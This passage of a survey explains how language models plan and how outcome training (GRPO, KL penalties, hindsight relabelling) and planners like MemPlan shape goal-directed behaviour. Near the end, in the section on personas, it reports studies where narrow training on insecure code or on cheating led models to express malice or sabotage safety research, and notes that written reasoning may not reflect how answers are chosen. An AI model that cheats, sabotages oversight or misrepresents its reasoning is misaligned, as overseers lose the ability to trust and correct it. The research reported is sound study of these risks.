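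The score of an earlier Gemini model, 2.5 Pro, fell from 155 to 146 on the disguised tasks, although the model produced far more reasoning on them. Its score rose in four domains, including from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld. The disguise removes information and can't make the problems themselves easier, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or the extra reasoning.

The results are strong evidence that recent models can plan from rules without familiar words. But random names do not hide the structure of a domain, such as how many actions it has and how their preconditions fit together. Corrêa and colleagues report evidence that models recognised some of the disguised domains. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use strategies it learned from the many discussions of Blocksworld in its training data, even on new tasks whose plans it could not have memorised.

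Debnath and colleagues tested the effect of names by renaming a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while leaving the rules unchanged. The language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the original names to 40 percent with every name changed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold. The problems were small, each solvable in 12 actions or fewer, and a 2,048-token output limit left the model little room to reason. The drop was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its problems were harder, which suggests that dependence on names is not a fixed property of language models.

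### Long plans and their cost

The models in the first version of the comparison wrote several valid plans of more than 500 actions. A single wrong action makes a plan invalid. A model with an independent 99.9 percent chance of getting each action right would write a valid 500-action plan only 61 percent of the time. The models must therefore have had a very low error rate per action on these tasks, or corrected errors in their working before giving the answer.

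Bohnet and colleagues cite the comparison as showing that language models solved Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and wrote valid plans of 1,194 actions. The original does not support this. In it, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest Blocksworld test task, and 1,194 is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 21 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks under their original names, and the published tables do not show that these included the largest.

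The planners also used far less computing power. LAMA ran on one processor core with at most 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that running it takes more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Their experiments with GPT-5 cost about $100. For a problem already written in PDDL, a classical planner is usually the more sensible tool. The comparison is more useful as evidence of what a general-purpose model can do without a planner.

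### Can a model find the shortest plan?

Any valid plan counted as a success in that comparison, however long. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could also find the shortest plans in Blocksworld. The prompt contained the domain, one solved example and the new problem.

They arranged the towers so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In the basic design, certain goal blocks are buried in different towers and have to end up stacked in a given order:

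shortest length = Σ 2 · (blocks on top of each goal block) + 2 · (number of goal blocks − 1)

Each block on top of a goal block takes two actions to lift off and put on the table. The lowest goal block stays where it is, and each of the others takes two actions to move into place. One problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. Gemini and LAMA both found a 22-action plan.

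The problems then grew in different ways. LAMA had 60 seconds for each one.

| How the problems grow | Problems | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Shortest plans by Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More towers, taller towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Taller towers, with only one goal block | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
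| More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

When Gemini succeeded, its plan was usually the shortest possible, and one of these shortest plans had 619 actions. LAMA is designed to find a plan quickly, and its plans became longer than necessary sooner than Gemini's did. With 14 towers and one goal block in each, LAMA's plan had 94 actions, while Gemini's had the minimum of 70. A second classical planner, which guarantees the shortest plan when it finishes, solved almost no problems in 60 seconds.

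The abstract describes Gemini as tracking the optimal length "with near-perfect precision". This fits many of its successes, but it solved only 61 of the 174 problems. The main text gives a success rate of about 58 percent for both series in which the number of towers grows, but the counts in the appendix work out to 33 and 36 percent. Some failures were complete breakdowns, such as a plan of 16 actions for a problem that needed at least 1,614.

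The 60-second limit also makes the planners look weaker than they might with more time; Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The problems also suit a solver that can exploit their structure, because the best strategy in the basic design is to uncover each goal block and then stack them. That strategy is no longer the best when each tower contains two goal blocks. Gemini still solved these problems but typically used 25 to 35 percent more actions than necessary. With eight towers, LAMA found the shortest plan, which took 84 actions, while Gemini used 110.

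### Why models that reason first do well

Bohnet and colleagues relate Blocksworld to the path-star task, the graph puzzle on which small next-token models fail. The table corresponds to the start node, and each tower to an arm. The prompt lists facts such as "block 34 is on block 3" in scrambled order, so finding what covers a goal block takes a chain of lookups. Gemini can write out this chain before it writes any action, whereas the small models had to give the first step of the path at once.

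Summaries of Gemini's reasoning fit this account. In the 22-action problem, the summary lists the seven blocks above block 3 and the three above block 16, followed by the actions in order. On the problems Gemini solved, the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates the problem step by step. They also consider whether it represents the towers as a kind of internal map that makes lookups easier, but testing that would require access to the model's activations.

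The proportional growth is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that drafted the whole plan in its working before copying it into the answer would also use a fairly constant number of tokens per action, however it chose the actions. The summaries also omit some of the reasoning. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model repeats a fixed pattern, such as "unstack everything above the goal block", without tracking the state after each action.

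They rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, to reduce the influence of familiar strategies. Gemini solved 14 of the 33 problems in which everything grew together and 14 of the 48 with ever taller towers. That was about as many as before, but not always the same problems. In the graph version, it failed some easy ones and solved some that had been too hard in their original form. Success near the limit therefore seems to depend partly on chance or on details of the presentation, so solving one problem is weak evidence of how reliably the model could solve others of the same size.

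### Constraints, time and numbers

Many practical tasks restrict how the agent may reach its goal. In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took ordinary planning problems and added constraints on the states a plan passes through. In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in another room, which takes four actions without constraints. The shortest plan grows to 14 actions if a green door must always stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room, and a purple box must end up in another room at some later point.

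Mantenoglou and colleagues asked models from 2025, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, for shortest plans. In Blocksworld, o3 found a shortest plan for 76 percent of problems with one constraint, 30 percent with three, 26 percent with five, 10 percent with seven and none with ten. With ten constraints, most models usually failed to find any valid plan. They took actions whose preconditions did not hold, lost track of where objects were, or ignored a constraint. The researchers could read DeepSeek R1's reasoning, which showed that the model looked ahead and backtracked but did not keep several alternatives open. It found one plan and then tried to shorten it, which does not guarantee a shortest plan.

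These constraints concern order. When actions take time, some of them can also overlap. A cook can chop vegetables while water boils, and the best schedule is the one that finishes soonest. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) tests such problems with between 5 and 100 actions and counts an answer as correct only if it achieves the shortest possible total time. It also includes problems that change partway through, where a solver has to repair the schedule without undoing finished actions or interrupting those in progress. Other problems include numerical limits. In one domain used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the agent can assign work to a server only if the server's load is below its capacity.

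Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on classical planning problems does not show how well it would handle durations, quantities or many constraints at once. The comparison also does not cover later models.

### From writing a plan to acting

A valid plan for a new, fully described problem is good evidence that a model can work out how to reach a specified end state. A lookup table could not cover so many new tasks, and a model that merely produced plausible text would rarely write hundreds of correct actions in a row. But the task requires no persistence, because it ends when the plan is written. LAMA, a classical planner, can also do it, yet LAMA stops after printing its plan and would not detect a truck breaking down on the way to Oslo.

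Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared planning with acting directly. They tested four models, with various prompts and agent designs, on 50 tasks in five domains. Ten of the tasks were unsolvable. In the offline version, the model read the problem and wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it made tool calls, some to inspect the world and others to change it. An attempt ended if the model tried an action whose preconditions did not hold, as it might in a real setting where mistakes are dangerous.

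Acting online should have been no harder than planning offline, because an agent could use its first few calls to read the problem, work out the same plan it would have made offline, and carry it out one action at a time within the limit on calls. The best offline setup solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks, but no online agent solved more than 40 percent. The online agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an impossible action. Adding a critic or a memory of past mistakes did not improve on a simple loop of reasoning and acting.

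The world and its rules were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the agents worked. One of the models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is much weaker than the best current models, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger systems. The result still shows that an agent can act worse than its model can plan.

An agent also has to cope with unknown facts. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using more recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash. In one of their two environments, the agent has to fetch a coin from a known room but does not know how the nine rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only as far as it has seen, while a bold one guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans whenever the environment rejects an action.

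Bold and cautious agents reached the goal about equally often, so bold agents could recover from wrong guesses when a mistake did not end the attempt, but they made many more failed attempts. Guessing saved effort mainly when the researchers supplied accurate statistics, such as "86 percent of the time, room 2 is directly east of room 1". Bold agents then needed about 40 percent fewer calls to the model than cautious ones. But models that wrote their beliefs as a PDDL file for a classical planner treated such statistics almost as facts. The researchers did not test whether agents given misleading statistics can abandon a confident belief that turns out to be wrong.

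Sometimes the right response is to report that the goal is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that their systems recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10 percent of attempts, although they almost never gave up on solvable ones. A system needs only one working sequence of actions to have a plan, but to know that no plan exists it has to rule out every sequence, usually by finding a general reason why none can succeed.

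These abilities may also develop separately. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about parts of planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning improved accuracy in judging whether an action was possible and what state would follow, but helped little in judging whether a state could ever be reached or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. Of the eight models that could properly use files to record visited states and dead ends, seven were no more accurate overall with them. An agent built on such a model could become better at choosing legal actions while remaining almost as likely to pursue an impossible goal until it runs out of time.

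## Training language models on outcomes

Developers relied largely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 to write out their working. In this method, a program checks the end result of each attempt. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

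### One update, step by step

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It judges each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same task, so it needs no separate network to estimate how well an attempt should go. With rewards of 0 or 1, the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes works like this:

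1. The model makes several attempts at one task, sampling its tokens as usual.
2. A program gives each attempt i a reward Rᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), over the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make every token more probable in attempts with a positive advantage and less probable in attempts with a negative one.

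Suppose the model makes four attempts at the path-star graph with start 4 and goal 15, writing some working before each answer. In attempts 1 and 4, it starts its working at 15, traces the path backwards and gets the right answer. In attempts 2 and 3, it starts at 4 and follows the wrong arm. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Attempt | First token of the working | Reward | Advantage |
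| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | +1 |

Suppose the model initially gives "15" and "4" a probability of 1/2 each, and has one adjustable score z for each token, with probabilities proportional to eᶻ. The update, averaged over the four attempts, raises the score of "15" by 1/2 times a step size and lowers the score of "4" by the same amount. With a step size of 0.2, the scores change by +0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of starting at the goal rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats over many tasks.

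All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so a pointless remark in a successful attempt becomes more probable, and a correct lookup in a failed attempt becomes less probable. Over many attempts, pointless remarks appear about equally often in successes and failures, so the changes to their probability roughly cancel, while useful steps become steadily more probable. Rewarding intermediate progress can speed this up but introduces its own measurement problems.

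A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. But if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). If a model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, every attempt in a group of eight will fail about 92 percent of the time. This is one reason why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more attempts per prompt than related methods.

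### How this differs from predicting text

Both kinds of training change the log-probability of tokens. Write ∇ for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest:

- next-token training moves along ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)
- outcome training moves along A · ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In the first line, xₜ comes from existing text and always has a weight of 1. In the second, the model generated xₜ, and the weight depends on the outcome of the whole attempt. As McGoldrick puts it, one loop makes a token more likely because it appeared in the training data, and the other because the sequence containing it received a high reward.

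The model trains on sequences it generated itself, so it has to continue from its own mistakes, which teacher forcing would have corrected. The success rates also come from its own attempts, so unlike the predictor in the three-card game, it does not plan around other people's later mistakes.

The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can identify the answer from the written reasoning, and whether that reasoning affects the answer. It concludes that outcome rewards alone do not ensure either. A model trained this way may write a plan that has little to do with how it chose its answer.

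### The trained model as a reweighted predictor

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, here the base model p. Let π be the model in training, x a whole response, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where the expectation is over responses from π. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

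π*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write p(x) in terms of π*(x) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence that makes some responses more probable and others less.

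Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear, but the correct ones keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. The result is p(x | success), the distribution you get by conditioning a predictor on success. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, from a modest update under a strong penalty to an update that treats the evidence as certain under a weak penalty.

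With graded rewards, by contrast, training at β = 0.01 multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0.9, by 22,026, so the model ends up producing almost nothing but the highest-scoring response. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation and dialogue. If several responses share the top score, as with yes-or-no rewards, any division of probability among them is equally good under this objective, so the model can settle on just one.

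Some recent training methods omit the penalty, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). This may matter less in practice than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often achieve little more than stopping training early would, before the model has moved far.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, since the penalised version is really inference. Describing the training this way doesn't make the trained model any less capable of pursuing a goal. At β = 0.1, the reweighted predictor in the table almost always produces a response that succeeds. An observer could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it was predicting successful responses or choosing them.

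The two descriptions also differ for agents. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through. But an agent controls only its own actions, and the world may respond at random. Suppose a base model is equally likely to take a safe option that always succeeds and a gamble that succeeds half the time. At β = 0.1, reweighting whole trajectories gives a distribution that no policy can produce, in which a third of the trajectories are gambles and nearly all of those gambles win. If the penalty applies only to the agent's choices, the policy that maximises J gambles less than 1 percent of the time, because the gamble's weight depends on its average reward. Outcome training therefore corrects simple conditioning's mistake of copying lucky successes.

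The formula also sets no practical limit on what training can produce. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, and at β = 0.072, a response with an initial probability of one in a million would become as likely as all the unrewarded responses together. However, the model has to generate the response before training can reinforce it, and it may never do so.

### More ability, or more reliability?

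Researchers disagree about whether outcome training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, and pass@k at large k roughly measures what the model can do at all.

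In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on outcomes, using problems in mathematics, programming and images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

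With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k, which suggests that new methods have to come from outside the model.

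The penalty did not preserve variety in their experiments, although the Bayesian reading might suggest that it would. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. By the formula, though, a penalty that weak would barely restrain the model, so this result doesn't show what a strong one would do.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices behind the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They also built a hybrid that ran the base and trained models at every step. It sampled from the base model unless the two models ranked different tokens first, which happened at about 4 percent of tokens. In those cases it used the trained model's choice. The table gives the percentage of problems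 solved.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained on outcomes | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

In the main comparison, the hybrid recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement in pass@1. Each borrowed token changed what the base model wrote next, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the improvement by itself. But a rule that inserted "Wait", which the trained model often writes before checking its work, cut the base model's accuracy from 10 to 4.5 percent. Outcome training seems to have taught the model when to check its work, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

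The base and trained models performed equally well at 256 attempts, which fits Yue and colleagues' account. The hybrid solved significantly more problems than the trained model at that point, so some of the coverage lost in training was recoverable. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Some successes at 256 attempts may also be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

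Cai and colleagues did raise the limit. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave the model a few solutions, written by a stronger model, to problems it could solve only rarely or not at all. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5. The supplied solutions gave training something to reinforce on tasks where the model would otherwise have produced only failures, so the gain is evidence for combining such solutions with outcome rewards, not for using outcome rewards alone.

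On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, the results are the opposite. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that the trained agent's lead over the base model widened as the number of attempts increased. Imitation training on matched data reduced what the agent could do on the same tasks, so they attribute the gain to the agent's exploration rather than the data. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

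*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that outcome training improves small steps the model can already do, and that the model then combines them into solutions the base model never produced. This explanation could reconcile the two sides. For example, if a task needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it completes the task about 6 times in a million. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time. Greater reliability at each step therefore looks like a new ability on the whole task, one that no practical number of attempts would have revealed in the base model. Tasks for agents often have many dependent steps, so the effect should be larger there than on a single mathematics problem.

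Reliability is valuable in itself for a system that steers toward an end state. An agent that books a train or changes a live database usually gets one try, and nobody is there to pick the one good result out of 256 attempts.

### Making the goal an input

In the training above, each task comes with a goal in its prompt, and an attempt that misses the goal counts as a failure. But a failed attempt still ends somewhere. If a shopping agent has to buy red shoes and buys blue ones, the record is a poor example for "buy red shoes" and a perfect one for "buy blue shoes". Hindsight relabelling keeps the actions and replaces the goal with one that the agent did reach:

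(s₀, a₀, …, s_T; goal g, reward 0) → (s₀, a₀, …, s_T; goal g′ = s_T, reward 1)

Developers can then use the new record to train a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) or a value function Q(s, a, g). The new goal can also be any state reached after the action, so a ten-step attempt gives 55 action–goal pairs. A group of attempts that all failed provides no training signal under GRPO, but it can still supply useful examples for this method.

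Relabelling can mislead a model when the recorded actions reached the new goal by luck. If a customer's message happened to reach an unusually generous clerk, a model trained on the relabelled record could learn that such messages obtain full refunds. Relabelling also helps only if failed attempts reach states that have something in common with the desired one. A failed proof of one theorem, for example, seldom proves another useful theorem.

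Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, used relabelled records to guide GPT-4 without changing its parameters. They first collected attempts by weaker agents. For each step, they recorded the situation s, the agent's stated strategy a, the next situation s′, and a goal g chosen at random from the later states of the same attempt. A language model summarised the situations and converted the text into lists of numbers, and a small network learned Q(s, a, g) from them. Its training target was

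r(s, g) + γ V(s′, g)

where r(s, g) is 1 if s is the goal and 0 otherwise, and V is the value of the next situation. They trained V toward the better strategies in the data instead of the average one, so the estimates are less tied to the weak agents' later mistakes.

When GPT-4 proposes a strategy, a language model generates four possible outcomes, two good and two bad, and the network estimates the probability of each. GPT-4 receives the estimates and may revise its strategy once. In one conversation, the agent was trying to persuade a sceptical donor and planned to describe the charity's achievements. The network estimated a 58 percent chance that the donor would remain unconvinced and an 11 percent chance that he would become interested, so the agent changed its plan to sharing financial reports.

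Hong and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that meets a customer's description. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, it plays Merlin, who knows which players are evil and has to guide his side without revealing himself. In a persuasion task, it asks a person simulated by GPT-3.5 to donate up to $2 to Save the Children.

| Method | WebShop: all conditions met | Avalon: games won | Average donation |
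| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, reasoning before each action | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| GPT-4 with general search, 30 simulations | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
| Specialised search for each task, 30 simulations | 48% | 42% | $0.74 |
| GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning | 32% | 19% | $0.36 |
| GPT-4 with goal-conditioned values | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| Same, with one estimate of overall success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
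| Same, picking from five strategies instead of revising | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |

The improvement over plain GPT-4 is large. The lead over specialised search is less certain, because each figure comes from 100 runs and a five-point difference in Avalon could easily be chance. Speed is a clearer advantage, with a decision taking 5 seconds in WebShop and 6 in Avalon, compared with 46 and 62 seconds for the specialised searches. The comparison with reinforcement learning provides little evidence about the two methods, because GPT-2 is a far weaker model than GPT-4.

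The last two rows show that GPT-4 needed both the list of outcomes and the chance to revise, but not how much the learned probabilities mattered. Neither version kept the imagined outcomes while replacing their probabilities with arbitrary ones, so GPT-4 might have benefited simply from thinking about what could go wrong. The probabilities may also be inaccurate, because every training goal was a state that the recorded attempt later reached. The examples show which outcomes can follow a strategy and how soon, but include no cases where the outcome failed to follow.

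A value function of this kind can in principle evaluate any outcome that someone describes, but Hong and colleagues had to train a separate one for each task. They also warn that the system relies on a language model to imagine the right outcomes. The system can therefore accept many goals within shopping or persuasion, but it can't steer toward an arbitrary end state in an unfamiliar domain.

### Does the goal belong to a character?

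A model trained on outcomes may behave as if it has a goal, but some researchers think the goal still belongs to a character whose words and actions the model predicts. This view draws on Andreas's work and on related ideas developed in 2022 and 2023 by the pseudonymous writer janus and by Shanahan and colleagues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, applies this view to AI assistants. In this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, called personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant pursues a goal, the model has that goal only in the sense that an author has the goals of a character in a novel.

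Some evidence for the persona account comes from how training on one task affects behavior on others. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The persona account explains this by what the code implies about its writer, since a person who secretly adds security holes is more likely to be malicious. It also predicts that the effect should disappear if the requests in the training data ask for insecure code, because complying is then no sign of malice. Researchers have confirmed this using essentially the same code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports a similar result, in which learning to cheat on programming tasks made Claude more likely to sabotage safety research unless the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat.

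Studies of activations also support the account. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already existed in the base versions, where it represented helpful professionals. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had become malicious after narrow training and found a feature that strongly controlled the change. This feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

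The opposing view is that outcome training can create goals in the model itself. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play without any characters to imitate. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, networks that started from random parameters learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about people who pursue goals, so adapting that knowledge may be the easiest way to increase reward during training. But this is an argument about what training is likely to produce, and enough training could produce something else.

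Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that is hard to explain if the trained model only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model has to answer a simple probability question, which it tends to prefer, or help poison a city's water supply. Heads led to the harmless question. When asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" with a probability of 88 percent and "tails" with a probability of 1 percent. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

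The words belonged to the user, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own part of the conversation. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have acquired the preferences, that the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or that the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also isn't evidence that the model acts on a goal of its own, because predicting a coin flip has no effect on a real coin.

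Post-training also creates a few new features. In one study, under 1 percent of a post-trained model's features were absent from the base model, and many of these related to typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing a request. Because of this finding and the coin flips, Marks and colleagues reject the strictest version of the simulation view, in which a post-trained model is only a conditioned predictor. The Bayesian formula describes the optimum of one training objective, and a real network may reach similar behaviour by other means.

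Marks and colleagues describe one intermediate possibility, a model that developers have trained to keep users talking. It might learn to switch to a different character whenever a user seems bored. None of the characters would have the goal of prolonging the conversation, but the system as a whole would. Researchers would miss this goal if they studied only the characters, but they could detect it by changing the users' reactions and watching what the system did.

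The scope for such goals depends partly on how much post-training adds to the base model. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence on both sides of this question. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their original training data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

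Anthropic is confident that the persona account explains an important part of how current assistants behave. It is not confident that the account explains everything or will still hold as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training increased substantially, though they describe this as an impression, not a measurement. They expect that much more post-training could lead to goals that belong to no character, and they think this may be more likely on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

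## Planning with subgoals, search and learned world models

Outcome training changes a model's parameters but does not specify how the trained model should work toward a goal. Developers can also build the goal-directed computation explicitly, around a language model or beside it. Such a system needs to represent the goal, predict what an action will do, and choose the action. A classical planner such as LAMA reads the goal as a condition in a file, predicts the effects of actions from written rules, and chooses actions by search. Newer systems use a language model for some of these tasks and separate programs or networks for others.

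### A classical planner that chooses the actions

One option is to keep the language model out of the planning. LLM+P, a system from 2023, used a language model to translate a problem into PDDL, ran a classical planner on it, and translated the plan back into ordinary language. But a classical planner needs a complete description of the initial state, and a household robot that has to put a mug on a desk may not know which cupboard the mug is in.

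Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, fill such gaps with placeholders. Their system repeats four steps:

1. A small language model converts the latest observation into facts, such as "the drawer is open".
2. A program writes a new PDDL problem. The missing mug is a placeholder, and each place it might be is a hypothesis that the planner can check at a cost.
3. A classical planner finds a plan.
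4. The language model converts the plan's first action into a command, and the system carries it out.

The search favors likely places because checking them carries a lower penalty. Checking a place with a relevance score of 0.5 or more adds a penalty of 1, the same as an ordinary action, while checking one with a score of 0.2 adds 4. If the program checks a place and the mug isn't there, it removes that place from all later planning problems.

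MemPlan completed all 134 simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, averaging 6.9 actions per task. An agent that used GPT-5.1 to reason before each action completed 98.5 percent of them, averaging 10.9 actions and using three times as many tokens. The planner mainly saved actions and tokens on these tasks, but it raised the success rate more in Robotouille, a cooking simulation. When actions took effect immediately, MemPlan completed 71.2 percent of tasks and the GPT-5.1 agent 63.6 percent. When some effects were delayed, the figures were 41.3 and 24.7 percent.

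MemPlan depends on a correct file of rules. Song and Hoehndorf had GPT-5.1 draft the rule files for seven text games, and two needed repairs before the planner could use them. Removing MemPlan's memory of failed searches lowered the average score on those games from 1.00 to 0.64, because the agent kept checking the same places. But the memory can also preserve mistakes. If the agent misreads a single observation, it can permanently rule out the place that holds the object it is looking for.

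### Tree search

If no one has written down the rules, the language model can predict the results of actions itself. A tree search starts from the present state, has the model propose several actions and predict the result of each, and scores those results. It then repeats this from the most promising results. Five candidate actions at each of four steps give 625 possible sequences, so the search skips those whose early results score poorly.

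*Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) describes two early search methods, both from 2023. Tree of Thoughts searches over partial solutions. RAP uses the language model as a world model and runs Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and uses the results to update the scores of the choices that led to them. This kind of search can help considerably, as it did for GPT-4 in Hong and colleagues' shopping tests.

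A wrong prediction near the top of the search tree affects every branch below it. The search also needs a list of candidate actions, but a chemist who can pour any amount between 0 and 10 litres has infinitely many.

### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built means-ends analysis into the General Problem Solver, an AI program from the late 1950s. The method finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then chooses an action that would reduce it. If something prevents that action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. An unknown quantity can also count as an obstacle, so the method can calculate it instead of guessing.

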